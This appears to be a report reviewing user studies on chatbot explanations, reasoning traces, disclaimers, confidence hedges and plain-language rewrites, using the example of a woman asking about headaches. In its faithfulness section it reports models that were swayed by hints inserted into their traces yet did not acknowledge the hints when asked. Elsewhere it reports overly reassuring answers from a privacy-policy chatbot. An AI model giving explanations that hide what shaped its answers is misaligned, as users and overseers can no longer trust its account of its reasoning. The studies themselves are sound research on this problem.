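Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, looked separately at how people respond to right and wrong AI answers. They showed high school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to check the answers themselves, but easy enough for them to get something from the explanations. Someone asking a chatbot about her headaches is in roughly the same position. The AI answered four problems correctly and four incorrectly, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether to accept its answer.

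Five groups of 25 people took part. In the table, "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Answer and a later argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
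| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Since half the answers were right, the last column can be calculated from the other two. For the full trace, it is 54.0 / (54.0 + 75.0) = 41.9%.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations persuade people to accept answers, right or wrong. Their figures give some support to this for after-the-fact explanations, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, but not for traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than the answer-only group and no more wrong ones, so they judged more answers correctly overall (60.4% compared with 53.8%). By the researchers' own measure, false trust was highest in the answer-only group.

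Showing arguments for and against worked best when the AI's answer was wrong, though overall accuracy was the same as with full traces. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of up to 14 points between two groups could easily arise by chance. The largest reduction relative to the answer-only group was about seven points. The format is promising enough to test on many more people.

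Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated 83% of the after-the-fact arguments as helpful, compared with 56.5% of the traces. But a different model wrote those arguments after the answer was fixed, so they could not be a record of how the first model reached it.

People accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful, and judged 56% of those answers correctly. They accepted only 36% of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful, and judged 67% of those correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning. If so, rewriting every trace into clear prose could remove one of the few signs of a wrong answer that lay users can see.

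### Length and detail

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers tentative evidence that people catch more errors in chatbot answers of medium length. Twenty-four professionals judged 15 answers to critical-thinking questions. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and seven contained planted errors. The researchers grouped the answers by length and estimated that people caught 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, compared with 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones.

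The 95% confidence intervals for these estimates were wide and overlapped: 36 to 71% for medium answers, 13 to 42% for short ones and 17 to 49% for long ones. There were also only seven wrong answers, an average of two or three per length. The researchers did not write the same answer at several lengths, so the errors in the medium-length answers may have been easier to spot. Friedman and colleagues suggest a possible "sweet spot" in their discussion but conclude that length alone does not reliably improve performance, so the study does not prove that medium-length explanations are best.

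The planted errors were also unusual. The researchers changed the final conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact, so a careful reader could notice that the two did not match. When a chatbot makes a mistake early on and reasons consistently from it, there is no such contradiction.

Detail matters separately from length. Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022), in *Explanations that backfire*, showed 573 people an AI system that either prioritised patients for treatment or predicted whether offenders would reoffend. Participants got no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. Simple explanations had stronger effects on trust and understanding than detailed ones, which the researchers discuss as a possible case of information overload. However, participants reported their own impressions of the explanations, so the study measured perceived understanding. In Palod and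 colleagues' experiment, people's impressions were a poor guide to whether an explanation had helped them judge the answer.

Yang, Lu and Cooke (2026), in *Demystifying AI for the Workforce*, studied workers whose pay and penalties depend on algorithms, such as delivery riders. *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, from the Journal of Management Studies, reports 1,107 participants. The researchers compared several kinds of explanation, including two that a rider might receive after a penalty. A local explanation gives the reason for a particular decision, such as exactly how late a delivery was. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the outcome, such as taking a different route.

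Macquarie University's *TMI AI* (2026) found that each kind of explanation was useful by itself, but workers were less willing to accept decisions when they received both at once. The paper attributes this to the mental effort of working through the reason and the hypothetical together. Yang told Information Age, in *AI bosses causing headaches for gig workers*, that counterfactual explanations were "super effective" when delivered simply.

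Acceptance is a questionable goal for an explanation, though. A rider who learns that she was four minutes late, and that only a dangerous shortcut would have saved the time, may reject the penalty because she understands it. Measuring acceptance does not distinguish her from a rider who gave up reading. The result supports introducing one kind of information at a time, but it does not show that workers given both understood less.

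### Explanations that helped people catch errors

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that explanations helped a great deal on law-school logic questions much like those Fernandes and colleagues used. Eighty university students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions after seeing ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw, respectively, ChatGPT's explanations, explanations written by human experts, and ChatGPT's stated probability for each option.

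| | Answer only | ChatGPT's explanation | Expert explanation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |
| Right AI answers accepted | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Wrong AI answers replaced with the right one | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |

The last row shows how often students recovered from the AI's errors, meaning that they rejected the wrong answer and found the right one. Students who saw only ChatGPT's answer did so in 22 of 80 cases. Those who saw its explanations did so in 38 of 80, which is still less than half.

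Most of the improvement in students' scores came from the questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly. These made up 60% of the test, and students' acceptance of the answers rose by 26.7 points, which added 16 points to the overall score. Students also got better at correcting ChatGPT's wrong answers on the other 40%, which added eight points. The explanations therefore made students more trusting and more discerning, whereas Fernandes and colleagues' summaries raised trust but left performance unchanged.

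The prompt may explain much of this disagreement. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for one or two sentences about each of the four answer options and showed students the unedited output. Even when ChatGPT chose the wrong option, students could compare its comment on that option with its comment on the right one. The summaries in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment condensed the reasoning behind the model's own answer, so a reader who suspected a mistake may have had little to compare it with. Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against an answer, like Cohen and colleagues' explanations, give the reader reasons to doubt the AI's choice.

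Cohen and colleagues' work with visual puzzles fits this account. They had 27 students choose the missing panel in a pattern of shapes, then showed them the AI's answer and finally an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the answer and stayed there (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation. To get the written explanations, the researchers prompted the AI for three or four lines of logic behind the best choice and did not ask about the alternatives. However, the puzzles also differed from the logic questions in other ways. Readers have to translate a verbal description back into shapes before they can check it, and some of the explanations were heatmaps from a different model.

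Other differences between the two logic experiments could matter just as much. Cohen and colleagues' answer-only students scored below the 60% they would have got by copying ChatGPT every time, so they could have gained a lot just by trusting it more. Fernandes and colleagues' answer-only group already outscored the model. Cohen and colleagues' students were also all from science and engineering fields, and nobody tested their English. They were paid in Israeli shekels, so many may have been reading in a second language. If so, a plain restatement of each option could have helped them understand the question.

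Each group had only 20 students, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, one of which is probably a misprint. Neither experiment compared a comment on every option with an account of one line of reasoning. Until someone makes that comparison, the format remains the most useful explanation of the disagreement, because a company could act on it.

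### Finding the faulty step

Another way to help people catch errors is to make each step of the reasoning easier to inspect. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) planted errors in worked solutions to school maths problems and presented the solutions in four formats. One was ordinary text. The other three showed the solution as highlighted steps, lines of simple code or a diagram, with buttons for moving through it. These three also kept the problem and a summary of its key figures visible beside the solution, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

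The 125 students in the analysis each reviewed ten solutions in one format, decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, picked out the faulty step. Those who saw the diagram labelled 85.6% of solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those who saw ordinary text. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average.

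Picking the faulty step is a much better test because students could not pass it by being suspicious of everything. On this test, the diagram group scored 85.2%, the code group 80.1% and the highlighted-steps group 79.3%, compared with 66.1% for ordinary text. Students using the interactive formats were also slightly faster, but the differences in time were not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three, though their separate comparisons between formats support the gains in finding errors.

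In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people compare six formats for GPT-5's reasoning. Plain step-by-step text worked best. People located the planted error in 95.5% of flawed traces and wrongly saw an error in 7.7% of sound ones. When the model first set out a plan and then carried it out, people located only 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of sound traces. The planned format was still the most popular, chosen by 26% of participants compared with 22% for plain steps.

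There were too few false alarms to conclude much from them. Each participant judged one trace per format in this part of the study, so the gap between 7.7% and 19.2% is probably two mistakes versus five. The gap in locating errors is much larger and fits what participants reported. More of them named plain steps as the easiest format for spotting errors, even though they preferred the planned format overall.

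Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same but made each step easier to compare with the original problem. Lim and colleagues asked the model to organise its reasoning differently, which gave readers a plan or a set of subproblems to follow as well as the calculation. Extra structure seems to help readers if it shows them where to find the figure they need to check, but may hinder them if it only gives them more to read.

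Diagrams do not suit every task or user either. In *Graphionale* (2026), presenting the reasoning as a graph reduced overtrust on verbal problems, but only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Those people rated the graphs less usable and less helpful than text. On visual problems, the graphs made people's trust match the AI's accuracy less well, whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. A chatbot company that chose its format by user ratings could therefore reject one that reduced overtrust.

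### When a clear explanation is false

Besides judging the chatbot's answer, the woman with the headache may want to know why it gave that answer. Even a clear explanation can mislead her about this if it doesn't reflect what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects that process, and it is separate from whether the reader understands the explanation and whether the answer is correct.

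To judge whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to change something that might have influenced the answer and see what happens, because they can't tell from reading the explanation. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes such an experiment. A model generates its answer partly from its own reasoning trace, so the researchers inserted sentences into the traces of three leading models, which processed the sentences as if they had generated them. The researchers knew exactly what they had added and could compare the answers with and without it.

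Across 45,000 samples, the inserted hints reliably changed the models' answers. This is evidence that traces affect answers and are not just written to justify what the model would have answered anyway. But when the researchers asked the models directly about the hints' influence, the models systematically failed to acknowledge it. The explanation a user gets afterwards can therefore omit the part of the trace that affected the answer.

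The same paper cites earlier experiments in which a bias in the input changed the answer but did not appear in the trace. A user who opens the full trace is still closer to what produced the answer than one who asks for an explanation afterwards, but she cannot assume that the trace includes everything important. The summary that most chatbots display can also omit or smooth over parts of the trace.

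Suppose the chatbot advises the woman to see a pharmacist because of a hidden company instruction to recommend pharmacists for questions about medicines. When she asks why, it replies that she takes ibuprofen most mornings and that a pharmacist can help her cut down. The reply is relevant, medically sensible and easy to follow. She could get full marks on a comprehension test about it and still be mistaken about where the advice came from. Better wording would not help, because she already understands the explanation, which leaves out the instruction.

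This limits what a company can honestly promise when it labels a panel "how I reached this answer", but it matters less for deciding whether to take the advice. The woman can look up whether frequent painkiller use can cause headaches, and the answer does not depend on what led the chatbot to make the claim.

### Something to check

Lay users benefit more from explanations that give them something to check than from accounts of how the model reasoned. Such accounts may be unfaithful, and even faithful ones are of little use to people who cannot tell good reasoning from bad. The better results in these experiments mostly came from explanations that gave people something to compare, such as a comment on each option or a calculation next to the figures it used. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while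 sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

A full trace can also contain details that help a reader judge the answer, such as an assumption she knows to be false or a step where the model changes course. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who said they could not solve a problem, those who saw a full trace correctly judged 58.9% of answers, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer. But readers have to find these details among everything else in the trace, and a summary may leave them out.

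People may not use the evidence they are given. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people did a writing task using a system that split an AI's answers about research papers into separate claims and matched them with evidence. They trusted the AI less than when they used an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on its text did not change significantly. One possible reason the researchers give is the effort of learning a new interface in limited time. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, fewer than three in ten participants described comparing the chatbot's reasoning with their own, though they had plenty of opportunity to do so.

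Checking therefore has to be quick and within the user's ability. The woman cannot assess a chain of medical reasoning, but if the chatbot writes, "I am assuming you take ibuprofen on more than 15 days a month", she will know at once whether that is right. A link to the passage it relied on lets her see whether the page makes the claim. One sentence on the main alternative, and what would point to it, gives her a reason to reconsider if her symptoms fit that better. She can use all of these without believing that the text describes the model's inner workings.

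She can run a crude test of faithfulness. If the chatbot tells her that the ibuprofen determined its answer, she can describe the same headaches in a new conversation without mentioning the ibuprofen and see whether the answer changes. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so she would need to try each version several times to learn much. Few people will do this, but a company could run the comparison thousands of times before telling its users what its explanations reveal.

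## Experiments on telling users what an AI system gets wrong

A company can also warn users that an answer may be wrong and let them decide whether to check it. The woman with the headache might see only the standing disclaimer that the chatbot can make mistakes, or she might see a warning about her topic, such as "this is not medical advice". Or the chatbot might express doubt about this one answer: "I'm not sure, but it could be the ibuprofen".

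Researchers know much more about how warnings of AI errors affect reliance than about whether people notice or understand the warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors. Nearly all measured reliance, and only two examined whether people became sceptical of an answer.

### Standing disclaimers

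General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In one experiment they describe, Kıyak and colleagues asked medical students to make diagnoses with ChatGPT's help. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much of its advice the students took. In another experiment, on misinformation, a general warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but no better at resisting particular false claims.

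Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a better result. They asked 400 US adults to answer two hard LSAT questions and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. For one group, all the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

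On the LSAT questions, people who saw this disclaimer rejected 56% of the wrong advice that conflicted with their own answer, compared with 44% for people who saw plain advice. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice (71% compared with 66%). Neither difference was clear by itself, but the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted was significantly higher with the disclaimer (1.62 compared with 1.17). The disclaimer did not clearly improve people's estimates of the jars.

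The LSAT result may not carry over to everyday use. Participants had already committed to an answer, which they could compare with the advice, and each saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues doubted that the effect would last, because people respond less and less to a warning that they see repeatedly and that usually turns out not to matter (habituation). Their experiment took about ten minutes, too short to measure this. Chat histories cover longer periods, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users type next and mostly don't show what users believe.

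Habituation is only part of the problem. The disclaimer appears whether the answer is right or wrong, so even someone who read it carefully every time would learn nothing from it about a particular answer.

### Warnings tied to a topic

Chatbots used to add medical disclaimers to their answers much more often. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted answers that said the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share of such answers fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025.

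The 2022 rate is uncertain because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and models from the same year could differ greatly. In 2024, for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. By 2025 the rate was close to zero for all four models tested. The researchers finished collecting answers in April 2025, so the count does not cover the models people use now. They collected the answers through the developers' programming interfaces, which would miss any warning that a chat product displays around the answer.

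Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer. They would therefore have counted the ibuprofen reply, which suggested seeing a doctor or pharmacist, as having none, although that suggestion was more useful to the woman than "I am an AI" would have been. Questions about medicines rarely got a disclaimer in any year, averaging 2.5% compared with 14.1% for questions about symptoms and treatment.

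The count of what models wrote doesn't show whether readers were safer when disclaimers were common. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tried to measure readers' responses by showing 52 people short paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner. The medical version was "This is general information, not medical advice." Placement made no significant difference to how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them.

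These ratings are probably a poor measure of real influence, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the bold version. One participant said they felt more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. If many people react this way, disclaimers could raise trust without helping anyone find errors, much as summaries of a model's reasoning did. Todkar's sample was small and most participants had master's degrees, so the study cannot show how common this reaction is.

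A topic warning can be informative if the system makes more mistakes on that topic than on others. Users can't learn from "Not medical advice" whether the system makes more mistakes on medical questions. A more specific description may work better. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues cite, people caught more errors after learning where the AI tended to fail. None of the studies in their review compared a risky topic with a safer one, so it is unclear whether people already check medical answers more carefully.

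### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of hedges, phrases that express doubt about a particular answer. The researchers asked 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions. All participants could search the web, and most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

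| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |

First-person hedges clearly improved accuracy, while the gain from general hedges could have been due to chance. Even with hedges, people were much worse at spotting the AI's errors than those who searched the web without seeing its answers.

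Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, but 102 of the 186 people in the two hedging groups said the system was unsure when it could not answer a question properly, for example because its sources conflicted. That explanation was sensible but wrong. A few people suspected the system was trying to seem human or avoid liability.

Random hedges could improve accuracy because half of the AI's answers were wrong, so almost any extra caution helped. When the AI was right, a general hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, and when it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, the hedge would lower their overall accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%. As models improve, hedges need to match the models' errors more closely to be useful.

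Bo and colleagues tested a finer-grained display that highlighted the words in GPT-4o's advice to which the model had assigned the lowest probability. On the LSAT questions, participants rejected wrong advice more often (62%, up from 44%). They also seemed to accept correct advice less often (52%, down from 66%), though this drop could be due to chance. Participants found the advice less helpful with the highlighting. A word can have a low probability because several synonyms would fit equally well, so a highlighted word does not necessarily indicate a doubtful claim.

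### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), is the most detailed study of how well readers can tell what a model knows. It compares model confidence with human confidence. Model confidence is the internal probability, hidden from users, that the model assigned to its answer. Human confidence is a reader's estimate, from the model's explanation alone, of the chance that the answer was right.

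The calibration gap is the difference between how closely the model's confidence matches the accuracy of the answers and how closely the readers' confidence does. The researchers grouped answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. If readers gave a group of answers an average 80% chance of being right and only 55% were, the error for that group was 0.25. The overall score is the average of these errors, weighted by group size, so lower is better.

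The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and the readers separate right answers from wrong ones. Each is scored by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A reader can be well calibrated but discriminate badly. If she gave every answer a 90% chance of being right, and 90% were right, she would be perfectly calibrated, but her ratings would not show which answers were wrong.

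In total, 301 people rated 40 answers each. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three are now old models. In the first experiment, 122 people saw ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had varied in two ways:

- The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer.
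- It gave a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or only the statement of confidence (9 words).

Readers had the least confidence in answers worded as "not sure" and the most in those worded as "sure", as one would hope. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence. Long explanations may therefore weaken the effect of a chatbot's hedges.

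The researchers then estimated what would happen if the model's wording matched its confidence, so that it wrote "not sure" only when its internal probability was low.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
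| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Matching closed about 70% of the calibration gap and 65% of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, and about 50% and 35% for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, it closed all of the calibration gap, which was already small, and about half of the discrimination gap.

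These figures are probably optimistic, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot with matched wording. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best scores on those same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, matching closed a little over a third of each gap. However, people who used a chatbot with matched wording for weeks might learn to take its doubts more seriously.

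The choice of questions may also have made readers look more overconfident than they usually are. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o mini got only 63% right, compared with 85% in a larger sample. Readers who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated how well it did on these questions.

Recognising a doubtful answer did not help participants in the multiple-choice experiments find the right one. Matched wording did not make their own answers more accurate, because few of them knew the subject. The woman with the headache is better placed, because she can ask a pharmacist if the chatbot tells her it is unsure.

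### Whether models know when they are wrong

Matched wording requires a model that is less confident when it is wrong. Several 2026 studies test this in newer models, but they don't measure how the models' confidence affects readers' reliance. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still overconfident on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions. Two had better confidence scores than the human tester, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

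Some results suggest that a model's stated confidence reflects something other than the chance that it is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence predicted correctness less well than it predicted whether the model would stand by its answer or decline to give one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models expressed more confidence in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. On the narrow task in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), stated confidence was not a useful indicator of correctness for five of six leading models.

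A company can gauge a model's confidence without relying on what the model states. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Internal probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by how often the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, then verbal hedges. Stated percentages, such as "I'm 90% sure", matched it least well, although they look the most precise to users.

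Words also have a drawback, because people interpret them differently. Terranova and colleagues asked roughly ten native speakers of each of several languages what range of confidence a hedge implied. The English speakers' ranges were 23 percentage points wide on average. Japanese speakers read strong expressions of certainty as less certain than speakers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest expressions as more certain. A company that tested its hedges only in English could misjudge how speakers of other languages would understand them.

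Chatbots may also hedge less when users most need to know what is uncertain. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious.

### A warning on every answer or on a few

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. One version puts the same notice on all 100. Another puts a notice on 15, including 8 of the 10 wrong answers.

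| | Notice on all 100 answers | Notice on 15 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among those with the notice | 10 of 100 (10%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Wrong answers among those without it | No such answers | 2 of 85 (2.4%) |
| Right answers with the notice | 90 | 7 |

A reader who already knows that the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time learns nothing from the first notice, because it appears on every answer. Answers with the second notice have a 53% chance of being wrong, compared with 2.4% for answers without it. She could find eight errors by checking 15 answers that have the second notice, but she would have to check about 80 answers to find as many with the first.

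The selective notice in this example is good but realistic. It would score about 0.86 on Steyvers and colleagues' discrimination scale, counting ties as half. GPT-4o mini's internal confidence scored 0.85 on their larger sample of trivia questions, though a model may be worse at recognising its errors on headache questions.

### The errors without a warning

Defenders of the universal disclaimer can reply that if the chatbot marks only some answers as doubtful, users may assume the rest are correct and accept the two unmarked errors.

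Suppose selective notices do make users overtrust unmarked answers. If every answer carries a notice, a user who checks one in five at random will catch two of the ten errors on average. With selective notices, she could stop checking unmarked answers and still catch more than two errors by checking more than a quarter of the marked ones. She would lose something by overtrusting unmarked answers, but much less than she gained. The result would reverse if the notices were no better than random, because the 15 marked answers would include only 1.5 errors on average, and she would catch fewer than two even if she checked them all.

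Kim and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence against this overtrust. Hedging some answers did not make people noticeably more likely to accept errors in the others. When the AI was wrong but did not hedge, people answered correctly 43.6% of the time in the first-person group and 32.8% in the general group, compared with 33.0% among people who never saw any hedges. However, this was an exploratory analysis of a short experiment with random hedges. If the hedges had been accurate, people might have learned over time to be less careful with unhedged answers.

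These rates give a rough estimate of which errors people would miss in the example. Without notices, people would catch 3.3 of the ten errors. With first-person hedges on the 15 answers, they would catch 52.0% of the eight marked errors and 43.6% of the two unmarked ones, or about five in total. Nearly four of the five missed errors would have had a warning. On these figures, getting people to act on the warnings they see matters more than preventing the overtrust that selective warnings might cause.

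This treats all errors as equally serious. If one of the two unmarked errors were a dangerous dose of ibuprofen, it could do more harm than the eight marked errors combined. A company should therefore check which errors its warnings miss as well as how many, and might mark every answer about doses, whatever the model's confidence. It could also tell users how often unmarked answers are wrong, for instance about one in 40.

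## Fitting the depth to the user: rewriting, questions and expandable layers

In nearly all the experiments so far, everyone in a group saw the same text, regardless of what they already knew or wanted to find out. A chatbot can adapt to the reader by rewriting a difficult passage in plainer words, answering questions about it, or starting with a short account and adding detail on request. Researchers have tested all three, though mostly on medical texts, legal texts and other companies' privacy policies rather than on a chatbot's disclosures about itself.

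### Rewriting a difficult text

The largest test of rewriting comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used Gemini models to simplify 31 short texts, including extracts from biomedical papers, legal documents and personal finance articles. They then tested 4,563 adults, excluding anyone educated in the subject. Each person saw the original texts, the simplified ones or both, and answered two multiple-choice questions about each text.

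People who could look back at the text answered 48.2% of the questions correctly with the simplified version and 44.3% with the original, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). People who could not look back scored lower, but simplification helped them about as much. The gain was largest for biomedical texts, at 14.6 points, followed by finance (5.5), aerospace and computer science (3.8) and law (3.5).

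The legal texts are the closest to a privacy policy, but the evidence of a gain on them is weak. The margin of error on the biomedical gain was about six points either way. About as many people read the legal texts, so if the margin for those texts was similar, their 3.5-point gain could easily be due to chance, although Guidroz and colleagues describe it as significant.

Simplification also made people more confident, even where it did not help. Judging by the overall average, scores on the two remaining subjects, biology and literature, did not rise and may have fallen slightly, yet readers of both became clearly more confident in their answers. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor measure of comprehension. People got more than half the questions wrong even when they could look at the simplified text. They were paid survey participants with little reason to take their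 time, and someone who wanted to understand a text might do better with either version.

Simplifying a text doesn't always shorten it. *Making complex text understandable* (Ardila and Kakarmath, 2025) distinguishes simplification from summary, which may drop information, and from explanation, which often adds some. One passage, about a lung disease, grew from 90 words to 115 because the rewrite explained terms such as "emphysema" and "fibrosis". Correct answers to a question about it rose by 38 points, the largest gain in the study. Rewriting probably helps most when unfamiliar words are the obstacle. It would help less with the earlier example of a company that trains on rated answers whatever the user's settings, because the words there are easy and the hard part is the exception.

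### Checking what a rewrite changes

A rewrite is only useful if it keeps the meaning, and Guidroz and colleagues used a second Gemini model to check this. The model broke the original into single claims and looked for each one in the rewrite. It also listed any claims in the rewrite that had no match in the original. It then gave penalties for eight kinds of error:

| Error in the rewrite | Penalty |
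|---|---|
| A claim is missing | 2 |
| A claim is less specific | 1 |
| A claim has lost a nuance or connotation | 2 |
| The rewrite adds something false | 4 |
| The rewrite adds something off the topic | 1 |
| A claim has become factually wrong | 4 |
| A claim has changed significantly | 3 |
| A claim has changed slightly | 1 |

The researchers subtracted a tenth of the total penalties from a readability score on a scale of 1 to 10. Another model used the resulting scores to revise the instructions for simplifying, and the cycle ran 824 times before the scores stopped improving.

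This scoring lets readability make up for lost information. A missing claim lowers the score by 0.2 points, so a rewrite that dropped one claim and became one point more readable would score 0.8 points higher. The penalty is also the same whether the missing claim is the company's postal address or the fact that its staff can read chats. These weights may be reasonable for a news article, but for a disclosure, a company would need to list the facts that every rewrite must keep and reject any version that omits one.

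The comprehension test was a separate check, because the researchers wrote the questions without seeing the rewrites. If a rewrite lost a fact, its readers should have done worse on a question about that fact. Readers of the rewrites did do worse on some questions, and Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to chance or a distortion in the text.

However, a few questions cannot catch every change. In the rewrite of the lung disease passage, "increasingly recognized" became "becoming more common", but doctors may diagnose a disease more often even if no more people have it. The question was about what happens to the lungs, so a reader could answer it correctly and still be misled about how common the disease was. A similar error in a privacy notice could turn "you can ask us to delete your data" into "we delete your data when you ask", which changes a right to make a request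 into a promise.

### Asking a privacy policy questions

An assistant that answers questions about a privacy policy saves the user from searching it. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) describes PRISMe, a browser extension that rates a website's policy with a green, yellow or red smiley. Clicking the smiley opens a list of the main problems, then a more detailed dashboard and a chat with GPT-4o. In the laboratory, 22 people asked PRISMe 368 questions, and the researchers checked every answer.

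They then changed the chat so that the model received up to four relevant passages, picked out by a search program, instead of the whole policy. They told the model to decline if these passages did not support an answer. They put 339 of the original questions to the new version, which answered 196 and declined 143.

| Problem | Whole policy (368 answers) | Selected passages (196 answers) |
|---|---|---|
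| Invented information | 5 | 0 |
| Overly reassuring language | 12 | 0 |
| Relevant information left out | 12 | 5 |
| Answer too general | 8 | 2 |
| Question misunderstood | 4 | 0 |
| Contradictory signals | 2 | 2 |

The first version rarely invented information. Omission and reassurance were each more than twice as common, and a lay user is less likely to notice them because the answer may contain no false statements.

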